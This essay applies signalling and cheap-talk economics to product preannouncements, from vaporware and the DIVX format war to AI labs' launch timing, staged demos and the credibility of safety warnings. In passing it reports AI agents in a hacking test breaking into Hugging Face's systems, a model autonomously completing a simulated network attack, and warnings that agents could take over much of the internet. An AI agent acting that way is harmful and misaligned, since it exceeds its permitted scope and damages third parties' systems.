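An announcement signals to competitors that the incumbent plans to release a product, but also that it thinks the market could be profitable. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) studies a market where demand is uncertain. The incumbent and the possible entrant each have a private forecast of demand, and the incumbent's plans depend partly on its forecast.

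In a simplified version, a new market has a 50% chance of being good. A good market is worth 100 to the entrant if it has the market to itself and 50 if it shares it with the incumbent, while a bad market is worth nothing. The incumbent develops a product only if its forecast is favourable. The entrant invests more in research the more it expects to earn.

If the incumbent's forecasts are right 90% of the time, an entrant that believes its announcement would think the market was 90% likely to be good and expect to earn 45. If the entrant took silence to mean that the incumbent had no plans, it would expect only 10, because the incumbent had probably forecast a bad market. Every incumbent would like to look uninterested, so they all stay silent, including those that are developing a product. An entrant that understands this expects 27.5, still much less than 45. Ofek and Turut use the term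 *suddenware* for the strategy of developing a product while staying silent about it.

If the incumbent's forecasts are right only 55% of the time, its plans are weak evidence about the market. The entrant would expect 27.5 after a believable announcement, mainly because it would have to share the market, and 45 after silence. Every incumbent therefore wants to announce, whether or not it has plans. The entrant knows this, so it expects about 36 and invests less than it would if the incumbent had stayed silent. Bluffing therefore benefits an incumbent that forecasts poorly, although a good forecaster gains by keeping quiet.

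Honest announcements can also be an equilibrium when the incumbent forecasts well and would gain a lot if customers waited for its product. The proofs in the appendix to *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* show that waiting customers also attract the entrant, because it can sell to them too. This keeps an incumbent with no planned product from falsely announcing one, because it would face a stronger competitor and have no new product of its own.

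Customers who wait for the promised product can also delay buying the firm's current one. Another paper called *Vaporware* (2008) finds that false announcements are profitable only for a firm with a small enough market share, and only if the promised product is a large enough improvement. The larger a firm's share, the more of the delayed purchases would have been its own, so a firm with 90% of sales mostly delays purchases from itself. This makes vaporware less attractive to market leaders than critics usually suppose, although the leader in Haan's model can still gain by keeping a competitor out.

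### Do the predictions hold up?

Firms in the computer industry often announce products well before they can sell them, and Choi and colleagues note that many of these products arrive very late or never. Some of the firms may have announced early to discourage competitors, but honest overconfidence would cause the same delays.

A long gap between announcement and release is not a sign of dishonesty, because large business customers may need a year to plan. Even if a pattern of missed release dates is consistent with an attempt to deter competitors, it might have another cause. For example, firms that attempt more ambitious products may announce them earlier and finish them later. Researchers would need the firms' internal forecasts to know what the firms believed when they announced their dates.

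Sales figures can show whether an announcement changed what buyers did. In September 1997, about six months after DVD players went on sale in the United States, the electronics retailer Circuit City and its partners announced a competing format called DIVX. Customers would buy a cheap disc and pay again to watch it more than 48 hours after first playing it. Ordinary DVD players couldn't play DIVX discs, so people considering a DVD player had a reason to wait to see which format film studios would support.

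Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, found the data "generally consistent" with the DIVX announcement having temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD. An earlier version (Dranove and Gandal, 2000) had "Empirical Evidence of Vaporware" in its subtitle, but the published version referred to "preannouncement effects" instead. The new wording fits better because DIVX did reach the shops in 1998. The slowdown is therefore better evidence for Farrell and Saloner's account of true announcements than for Haan's account of bluffs.

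Announcing DIVX may have slowed DVD's adoption, but it didn't keep DVD out of the market. Circuit City abandoned DIVX in June 1999, and DVD became the standard format. DVD had large electronics firms and film studios behind it. A delay of a few months could matter more to a small company that was running out of money. With only one case, it is also hard to rule out other reasons for DVD's slow sales, such as a shortage of films on disc.

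The DIVX case also doesn't test Haan's prediction that a false announcement can keep a competitor from entering a market. There is stronger evidence that announcements make customers wait than that they make competitors quit.

### What the courts decided

American antitrust law has dealt with preannouncements for decades but has settled little about them. In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers long before customers could get them. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969, accusing it, among other things, of announcing products prematurely to hurt competitors. The department dropped the case in 1982, before the court reached a verdict.

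Franklin Fisher, an economist who had testified for IBM, defended announcing unfinished products in a 1983 book with two colleagues. Choi and colleagues quote their argument that truthful announcements help competition by informing people, and that a firm which lied would soon lose its credibility and its sales. The reputation model partly supports this, since it predicts that firms with good prospects will tell the truth. But it also predicts that weaker firms will lie, even when everyone knows they will suffer for it later.

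In 1994 Microsoft and the Justice Department reached a settlement, mostly about how Microsoft licensed its software. Opponents wanted the government to investigate claims that Microsoft also used false preannouncements to gain market power. In February 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the settlement, partly because it didn't deal with vaporware. An appeals court overruled him that June, holding that he couldn't reject a settlement for leaving out accusations the government had never made, so it didn't decide whether Microsoft had broken the law.

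According to Levy, a preannouncement violates antitrust law only if it is knowingly false and helps the firm gain, keep or use market power. Requiring that the firm knew the announcement was false protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also makes cases hard to prove, because outsiders can rarely tell a mistake from a lie. Choi and colleagues point out that it may even be unclear whether the announcement was false, since a court would have to decide whether the finished program delivered features that nobody had clearly defined when the firm promised them. A firm that tells the truth can still strand users of an older product without breaking this rule.

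## Why do AI companies launch against each other, and what do their demonstrations prove?

A company that has finished a product can still choose when to show it. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, within an hour of each other, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI counters Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3 Codex* treated the second launch as a reply to the first. OpenAI must have already built its model by then, but it could have timed the launch to follow Anthropic's.

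This table lists some launches that came close in time to a rival's. The dates for early September 2026 come partly from The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), those for September 22 from The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, and those for November from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

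| Date | Launches | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| February 15, 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5, then OpenAI's video generator Sora | A few hours |
| May 13–14, 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, then Google's annual developer conference | One day |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.3-Codex | Within an hour |
| September 1–3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra | Two days from first to last |
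| September 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna | A few hours |
| November 9–10, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Meta's Muse Ember, then general access to Gemini 4 Carbon | Same day, then one day |
| November 17–18, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, then Gemini 4 Neon | One day |

### How many of these could be coincidence?

Companies that frequently release models will sometimes do so on the same day by chance. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from four companies between January 1 and November 18, 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. OpenAI released some of its models together, so its 14 came out on only about 10 days.

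Suppose that Anthropic also launched on 10 days, that each company was equally likely to pick any of the 230 weekdays in the period, and that neither paid any attention to the other. The expected number of days on which both would launch is then

10 × 10 / 230 ≈ 0.43

There were at least two, February 5 and September 22. The chance of two or more under these assumptions is about 6%. If the companies launch only from Tuesday to Thursday, as they usually seem to, there are 138 possible days and the chance rises to about 16%. Coincidence is therefore a rather unlikely explanation, but still a possible one.

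When all four companies are counted, with 10 launch days for Google and 7 for Meta, chance alone would produce about 2.2 same-day pairs. The table has three from 2026, because Anthropic and Meta both launched on November 9. Chance would also produce more than four pairs one working day apart, so the launches of November 10 and 18 are hardly evidence of deliberate timing. A gap of a week is hardly evidence either. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 came out a week after Anthropic's latest model, but a randomly chosen date would fall within a week after an Anthropic launch about one time in five.

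The answer also depends on which releases count. Amar Ujala's list of OpenAI's models leaves out GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller, faster model that OpenAI released a week after GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, 2026). Counting minor releases like this one makes it more likely that companies' launch dates will match by chance. People also tend to notice the matches and forget the many launches that didn't coincide with another.

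The hour of the February launches is better evidence of deliberate timing than the date is. According to a news report carried by OODA Loop, OpenAI timed its announcement to land "at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. That last-minute change is hard to explain unless Anthropic knew what OpenAI was about to do. The shared 10 a.m. plan could have been a coincidence, since American technology companies often announce things at that hour.

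### Attention

The clearest insider account concerns GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch the model before Google's conference to draw attention away from it, and that the deadline had left safety staff too little time to check their work. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but the timing is consistent with their account. Google had announced the conference date well in advance, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before. A weekday chosen at random in May would have had about a 4% chance of being that day.

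Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT. According to a February 2023 New York Times report, which also relied on unnamed insiders, some OpenAI executives pushed to release a chatbot in November 2022 because they worried that a rival would release one first.

Launching at the same hour as a rival is a strange way to get attention, though, because the two companies have to share it. Suppose a launch gets 100 news stories on a day to itself, but two launches on the same day get 60 each. A company that launches now instead of waiting a week loses 40 stories, and so does its rival. This makes sense only if the company wants to reduce the rival's coverage nearly as much as it wants to increase its own, or if it fears that a week of unanswered praise for the rival would lose it customers.

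### Customers and investors

That fear is reasonable when a business is about to choose a supplier. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and said that two cheaper models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, would follow in the coming weeks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*. This gave customers tempted by OpenAI's low prices a reason to wait, as in the economists' models of preannouncement. Anthropic kept its promise, since TecAdmin lists both models as available in November.

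Prices are the best evidence that the companies watch each other closely, because a company can change a price overnight but not a model. On November 9 Anthropic charged $8 for each million *tokens* (pieces of text) that a customer sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 for each million the model produced, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later OpenAI cut the price of its best model from $10 and $50 to the same $8 and $40. At the cheap end, Meta's Muse Ember cost $0.10 and $0.50, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the basic rate for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5.

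Google instead halved the price of Gemini 4 Carbon until the end of November. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, presented the discount as a chance for companies to try the model before the price went up.

The evidence that companies launch models to impress investors is weaker. Anthropic filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public and released Fable 5.2 two weeks later. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) puts the planned sale at about $93.5 billion. A strong model would help the sale, but a company that releases 12 models in less than 11 months will usually have a launch within a few weeks of any important date. OpenAI launched just as often, even though it had put off its own share sale until 2027.

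### Not looking behind

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and at first gave it only to selected security specialists. Xataka's *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días* reports that Carbon led the main rankings for 13 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Fable scored 65 and Carbon 59. Google opened Carbon to paying customers the day after Fable's release, and Xataka concluded that Anthropic had apparently forced Google to do so.

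That is probably wrong, because Google seems to have been following its usual schedule. 9to5Google reported the announcement of the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, and TecAdmin dates its general release to October 13, also a gap of 13 days. According to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*, the programming site GitHub also made Carbon available to its customers the same day, which two large companies would struggle to arrange overnight.

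TecAdmin says that OpenAI "answered" its rivals with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. But Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* reported that some users had already found that name in their usage statistics for the week of October 26 to November 1. In one account, the model handled 19.8% of requests. OpenAI was therefore testing it on customers before a rival model, Fable 5.2, came out. OpenAI could still have chosen the launch date and price in response to Fable 5.2, which was eight days old when OpenAI's announcement compared the two models.

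A company with a nearly finished model can wait for the best moment to release it. If a rival launches first, the company gains little by waiting longer, so it releases its model too. This would explain why launches bunch together even when nobody planned it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on September 22, ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had agreed. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, called the models part of a price war. Both companies presented them mainly as cheaper alternatives to their flagship models, so the releases didn't strictly contradict a call to slow the most advanced work. Still, neither company seems to have been willing to let the other sell to its customers unchallenged for even a few weeks.

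### What a demonstration can show

When Google released Carbon, it showed a team of AI agents turning old photographs and engineering drawings into an interactive 3D exhibition about the Eiffel Tower from one prompt. The demonstration is good evidence that Carbon can do this at least once. A customer would also want to know how often it fails, and a demonstration the company chose is very little evidence of that.

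Suppose a strong model succeeds at a task 90% of the time and a weak one 20%, and a viewer thinks the company's model is equally likely to be either. If the company tries the task once, live, and succeeds, the viewer should be 82% sure that the model is strong. If it makes ten attempts in private and shows the best one, even a weak model will succeed at least once 89% of the time, so seeing a success should raise the viewer's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Google let customers try the new multi-agent feature on the day of the demonstration, which gave them a much better test than the demonstration itself.

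Live or edited, several well-known demonstrations have led viewers to believe more than was true.

In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard the day before Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. In an advertisement, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done that in 2004. After Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

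The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value is better evidence of what investors feared than of how Bard compared with Bing. Bard's one wrong sentence about a planet can't explain a loss that large. Investors were already worried that Google was falling behind, and a presentation in Paris on the same day hadn't reassured them. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including false figures attributed to a company's financial report, but Microsoft's shares didn't fall nearly as much when people noticed.

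In December 2023, Google published a six-minute video that seemed to show a person talking to Gemini while the model watched through a camera. In the video, Gemini commented on a drawing of a duck as the person drew it, and recognised hand gestures as a game of rock, paper, scissors. Google later confirmed that there had been no spoken conversation. Its staff had given Gemini still images from the footage with written prompts, including a hint that the gestures were part of a game. Google said in a note under the video that it had shortened the answers and delays, but didn't mention the still images, written prompts or hint. Gemini had recognised the pictures, but the editing created the impression that it could follow events as they happened.

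In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, said that hundreds of AI agents had built a web browser in about a week, writing millions of lines of code. Its chief executive said that the browser "kind of works". Many people took this to mean that agents could now build very complex software almost alone. Programmers who downloaded the code found that it wouldn't compile into a working program, and that it relied on existing open-source components for some of the difficult parts. After Cursor repaired the code, outsiders could use the browser to open simple web pages. The agents had done something impressive, but much less than the announcement suggested.

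When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it described how 16 copies of Claude had written a *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile Linux, a large operating system. Critics objected that it failed on a very simple program on some computers, and that Claude had surely seen the code of existing compilers in training. But Anthropic had published the code and admitted that the compiler relied on an older one for one step of starting Linux and produced slow programs, so people who read past the headline could get a fairly accurate idea of what Claude had done.

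A company also can't control every demonstration of its work. Before Fable 5.2 came out, people posted animations and a 66-second film that they said an unreleased "Claude Fable 5.5" had made. Kiến Thức reported that nobody had verified them. A set of files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, supposedly a test version of the next Mythos model, was a fake, probably made of random numbers. A rival that believed these claims would have overestimated Anthropic even though Anthropic had said nothing.

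### Which late models were vaporware?

Some of these companies also showed models long before customers could use them. The table gives the time from each announcement until most paying customers had access.

| Model | Announced | Available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | February 15, 2024 | December 9, 2024 | 298 days |
| GPT-4o's new voice mode | May 13, 2024 | September 24, 2024 | 134 days |
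| o3 | December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | May 2026 | Not by November 18, 2026 | At least 5 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 | November 10, 2026 | 13 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | None |

Sora has the longest completed gap between announcement and release but is a poor example of vaporware. OpenAI hadn't promised a release date, and it had given the model to a small group of testers and artists, so the product clearly existed.

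OpenAI gave a rough date for o3, a model designed to reason through difficult problems. Altman said in December 2024 that a smaller version would arrive around the end of January and the full model shortly afterwards. The smaller version came on time. In February he said that OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately, and in April he changed his mind. The full model was released two or three months late, and it wasn't identical to the version OpenAI had shown. It would count as vaporware under the dictionary definition that includes any missed date, but a definition that broad makes the word almost useless. The same is true of GPT-4o's voice mode, which missed OpenAI's promise to start testing it with subscribers within weeks.

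Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed its June and July dates, deserves to be called vaporware more than any of the others. It isn't among the 11 Google models that Amar Ujala counted up to November 18, and by then Google had moved on to Gemini 4. Customers who were waiting for it in May never got it. That makes it vaporware in the broad sense, but calling it vaporware in Levy's sense would require evidence of a lie.

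A delay can also be a sign of care. According to Rediff, OpenAI said it had held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's release for several weeks to build and test stronger protections. Customers and rivals had to take OpenAI's word for that, as they had to take Anthropic's when it held back Claude.

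## Can a warning about a dangerous AI system also be a boast?

When OpenAI said it had held back parts of GPT-6 Astra to build stronger protections, the statement could be true and still work as an advertisement. Customers heard it, but a regulator could also take it as a reason to step in, a rival as a clue to how good the model was, and an investor as a reason to buy shares.

### How much to show investors

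A company that needs money has to convince investors that it knows something valuable, but rivals can usually read whatever it publishes. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models research firms that can communicate what they know only by revealing information their competitors can use. Each disclosure makes the rest of the firm's knowledge less valuable. An earlier version (1980) described a firm that issues new shares to pay for its project.

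This example shows how such a firm might choose the amount. A strong laboratory has 20 secret methods and a weak one has 12. Each method is worth $5 million while it stays secret and nothing once rivals have it. Both laboratories need $30 million, and investors want a share worth that much in return. If investors mistake the strong laboratory for a weak one, they value it at $60 million and demand half of it. The founders' remaining half is then worth $50 million, because the company is really worth $100 million.

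If the strong laboratory published two methods to prove its strength, a weak one would gain by publishing two of its own. The weak laboratory would have ten methods left, worth $50 million, and investors who thought it was strong would demand only a third of the company. Its founders would keep about $33 million, compared with $30 million if they were honest. If the strong laboratory publishes three methods, the weak founders would keep only $29 million by doing the same, so they stay honest. The strong founders keep $55 million, and publishing a fourth method would give away another $5 million for no benefit.

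A warning that a model is too dangerous to release can impress the same investors without revealing any methods to rivals, although rivals do learn that such a model is possible. But the warning alone proves nothing, so investors need another reason to believe it.

### When a second audience keeps a speaker honest

The other reason may be that someone else is listening. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies how a second listener affects cheap talk. In its model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, and each of two listeners chooses between two actions after hearing the speaker's claim.

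For example, a laboratory's new model is either dangerous or ordinary. The laboratory wants investors to think the model is dangerous, and therefore powerful, but it wants the government to think it is ordinary and leave it alone. This table shows what the laboratory gains if each audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

| The model is | Investors believe the truth | Government believes the truth | Both believe the truth |
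|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +6 | −3 | +3 |
| Ordinary | −4 | +5 | +1 |

In private, the laboratory would tell investors that its model was dangerous and tell the government that it was ordinary, whatever the truth, so neither should believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. If it falsely claimed that an ordinary model was dangerous, it would gain 4 from investors but lose 5 to government restrictions. The laboratory does better by telling the truth in both rows, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

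The result depends on how the government reacts. If the owner of an ordinary model would lose only 2 from restrictions, a false warning would leave it 2 better off overall, and nobody could rely on warnings any more. The laboratory would have even more reason to exaggerate if the restrictions hurt its competitors more than itself.

A second audience can also spoil communication that would have been honest in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. In their example, a firm can talk credibly to investors in private, but a rival considering entering its market also hears what it says in public. If the firm cares more about keeping the rival out than about raising money, investors can no longer trust its public statements.

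The laboratory may prefer to say nothing even if its audiences would believe an honest statement. Investors may already assume that its model is powerful, while the government assumes that it is ordinary. In that case, using the numbers in the table, if the model is dangerous, the laboratory gets 6 by saying nothing and 3 by telling the truth. If the model isn't dangerous, it gets 5 by saying nothing and 1 by telling the truth. A laboratory that issues a warning anyway is giving something up, unless it expects a gain that the table leaves out.

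Some experimental evidence supports the theory. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that senders conveyed more information in games with a separating equilibrium than in games without one. Adding a second audience also changed how senders communicated with the first.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version. It said it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. By August, two researchers from Brown University had built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

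OpenAI gave up little by delaying the release, because it wasn't selling the model. The delay didn't protect the public for long, since other people could build a copy within months. OpenAI had said the model might be dangerous, not that it would be, so the lack of misuse doesn't prove the warning was insincere. But the episode gave people a reason to doubt later warnings.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It limited access to its partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, hoping to give the software industry time to prepare. According to WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, the partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The programmer Simon Willison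 (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the decision to limit access.

The restriction kept Anthropic from selling its best model to most of its customers. But according to mythos.one, an unofficial site, Anthropic released other models of the same class to the public on June 9, so most customers waited about nine weeks for one. It also reports that Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, because a company can usually provide computing for less than it charges.

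The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test didn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Still, Anthropic's claim clearly had some basis. Google, a competitor of Anthropic, could also try the model for itself.

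None of this shows why Anthropic publicised the claim. A company frightened by Mythos could have pointed to the same security flaws as one that wanted to advertise it, so even tests that showed whether the danger was real wouldn't reveal the company's motive.

### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's warning about Astra came less than a week after a boast about the same model. On a Sunday in early August 2026, the company announced that Astra had solved ten long-running maths problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). That Friday, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of the company's risk framework.

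OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that weren't publicly known.

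OpenAI carried out these evaluations itself. In August it had promised to let government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, but the September announcement didn't include their results. OpenAI did say it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check whether the flaws were real.

OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Security workers would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company had paused some training for two weeks and delayed a large training run until August 28. It warned customers that its new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

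These sacrifices are some evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but Astra's abilities weren't the only reason for them. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. After the break-in, even a company that cared only about its reputation might have stopped to repair its security.

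The rating is probably better evidence of sincerity. If OpenAI had only wanted to boast, it could have published Astra's test scores without calling the model Critical, a label that obliged it to add stronger protections during development as well as before release. However, OpenAI wrote the framework and decides when its protections are good enough, so it had some control over how much the label would restrict it.

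The announcement also reassured customers. OpenAI said Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and called Astra "our most aligned model to date". A business could conclude that Astra was unusually powerful and well behaved.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned about the whole industry. He argued that safety work was falling behind and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he thought a group of agents slightly more capable than those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet within "6 to 12 months". He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading laboratory, letting laboratories in democratic countries agree on limits, and eventually seeking an agreement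 with China.

The essay cost Anthropic almost nothing to publish, and the company was preparing to sell shares at the time, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had been making similar criticisms for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him accusing Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

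The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to follow the rules Amodei wants, and questions how independent the evaluators would be. METR, an organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei may instead be trying to prevent stricter government regulation.

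President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replies by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. His argument explains why a company might ask for rules, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Even Sacks accepted that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, though he objected that companies were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence.

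The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than the essay. METR's report and OpenAI both support Amodei's account of it, even though OpenAI had good reason to wish the attack had never happened. Altman's support for the essay is harder to interpret. It suggests he didn't see the proposal simply as a trick to slow OpenAI down, but OpenAI, as an established company, could also benefit from rules that keep out new competitors. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent audits too, but warned against letting "a handful of entities" control the technology, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

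Anthropic later made some larger sacrifices. The American Conservative reports that it is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. At the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, quotes him and says investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares.

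If the delayed model would have earned $10 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion in sales. But a 0.1% rise in the value of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders, so the publicity from a delay could be worth more than the lost sales. This doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings raised its share price, since investors may also have worried about the regulation Amodei was asking for.

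A laboratory that really fears its next model loses less overall by delaying it than one that only wants to look careful, because it also gains some safety. A costly signal depends on this kind of difference. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether a laboratory is being cautious or just isn't ready, as when Anthropic held back Claude. A laboratory that was waiting for new chips could announce the same six-week delay.

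### Why a rival might not believe a warning

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios reported that the companies increasingly believed the industry might soon need to slow down, but that none of them could risk doing so alone. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem by modeling two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

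The laboratories can wait for much stronger evidence than they should, which the paper calls a *hysteresis trap*. Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory $10 million and saves it $100 million if the danger is real. The laboratory should start the project once it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. But if falling behind its rival would cost it another $30 million, it won't act alone until it is 40% sure. If both laboratories think the danger is 25% likely, they would be better off starting safety projects together, but neither will go first.

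A laboratory could share its evidence that an AI system is dangerous, but its rival has to consider that the laboratory would gain by frightening it into slowing down. Selective disclosure makes the warning even less convincing. Suppose a dangerous model gives an alarming result in 60% of tests and a harmless one does so in 10%. A rival that starts out 20% sure of the danger should become 60% sure after seeing an alarming result from a single test, which is enough to make it act alone. If the rival instead assumes that the laboratory ran ten tests and showed only the worst, the same result should raise its belief to just 28%, which is too low to make it act.

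In the paper's model, a warning is most credible when the rival can soon verify the evidence itself. For example, suppose a false warning makes the rival pause until it can run its own tests, and a laboratory caught lying loses trust worth three months of progress. If the rival needs only one month to check, a laboratory that lies gains one month and loses three, so it tells the truth. If the rival needs six months, the laboratory gains more by lying than it loses, so the rival should be suspicious.

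A laboratory with a very long lead may be the first to see a danger and the least able to convince anyone else of it, because its rivals cannot yet check the warning. By the time they can, they may be close to building the dangerous system themselves, which leaves less time to respond. The laboratory can reduce this problem by giving rivals access to the model, as Anthropic did when it let Google try Mythos.

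The reactions to Amodei's essay fit this prediction fairly well. OpenAI, which was nearly level with Anthropic and had just had a serious incident of its own, agreed with him. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks Chinese companies are too far behind to catch up and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". But Chinese officials may have disliked the proposal regardless of what their own laboratories could verify, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

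Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a limited disaster would do little to slow racers if the winner would still take nearly everything. The risk could even speed up the race if each racer trusted itself more than its rival, because the worse the possible catastrophe looked, the more important winning would seem.

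## How can outsiders check a claim about an AI system?

A *capability claim* is a statement about what an AI system can do. How far rivals can check a company's claim, whether it is a warning or a boast, depends mainly on the kind of claim. This table lists six kinds, starting with the easiest to check.

| Kind of claim | Example | What outsiders have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a computer verifies | OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | How the model found the proof and how often it failed |
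| The performance of a released model | GPT-6 Astra | What the company's unreleased models can do |
| A score from an outside body's hidden questions | Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 test | Whether the model does as well at other work |
| A score from the developer's own test | Astra's rate of false statements | How the developer ran the test |
| A result from an unreleased model | OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof | Nearly everything until the evidence comes out |
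| A figure about internal work | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research | The records behind the figure |

### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 others needed repairs and that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises to add more.

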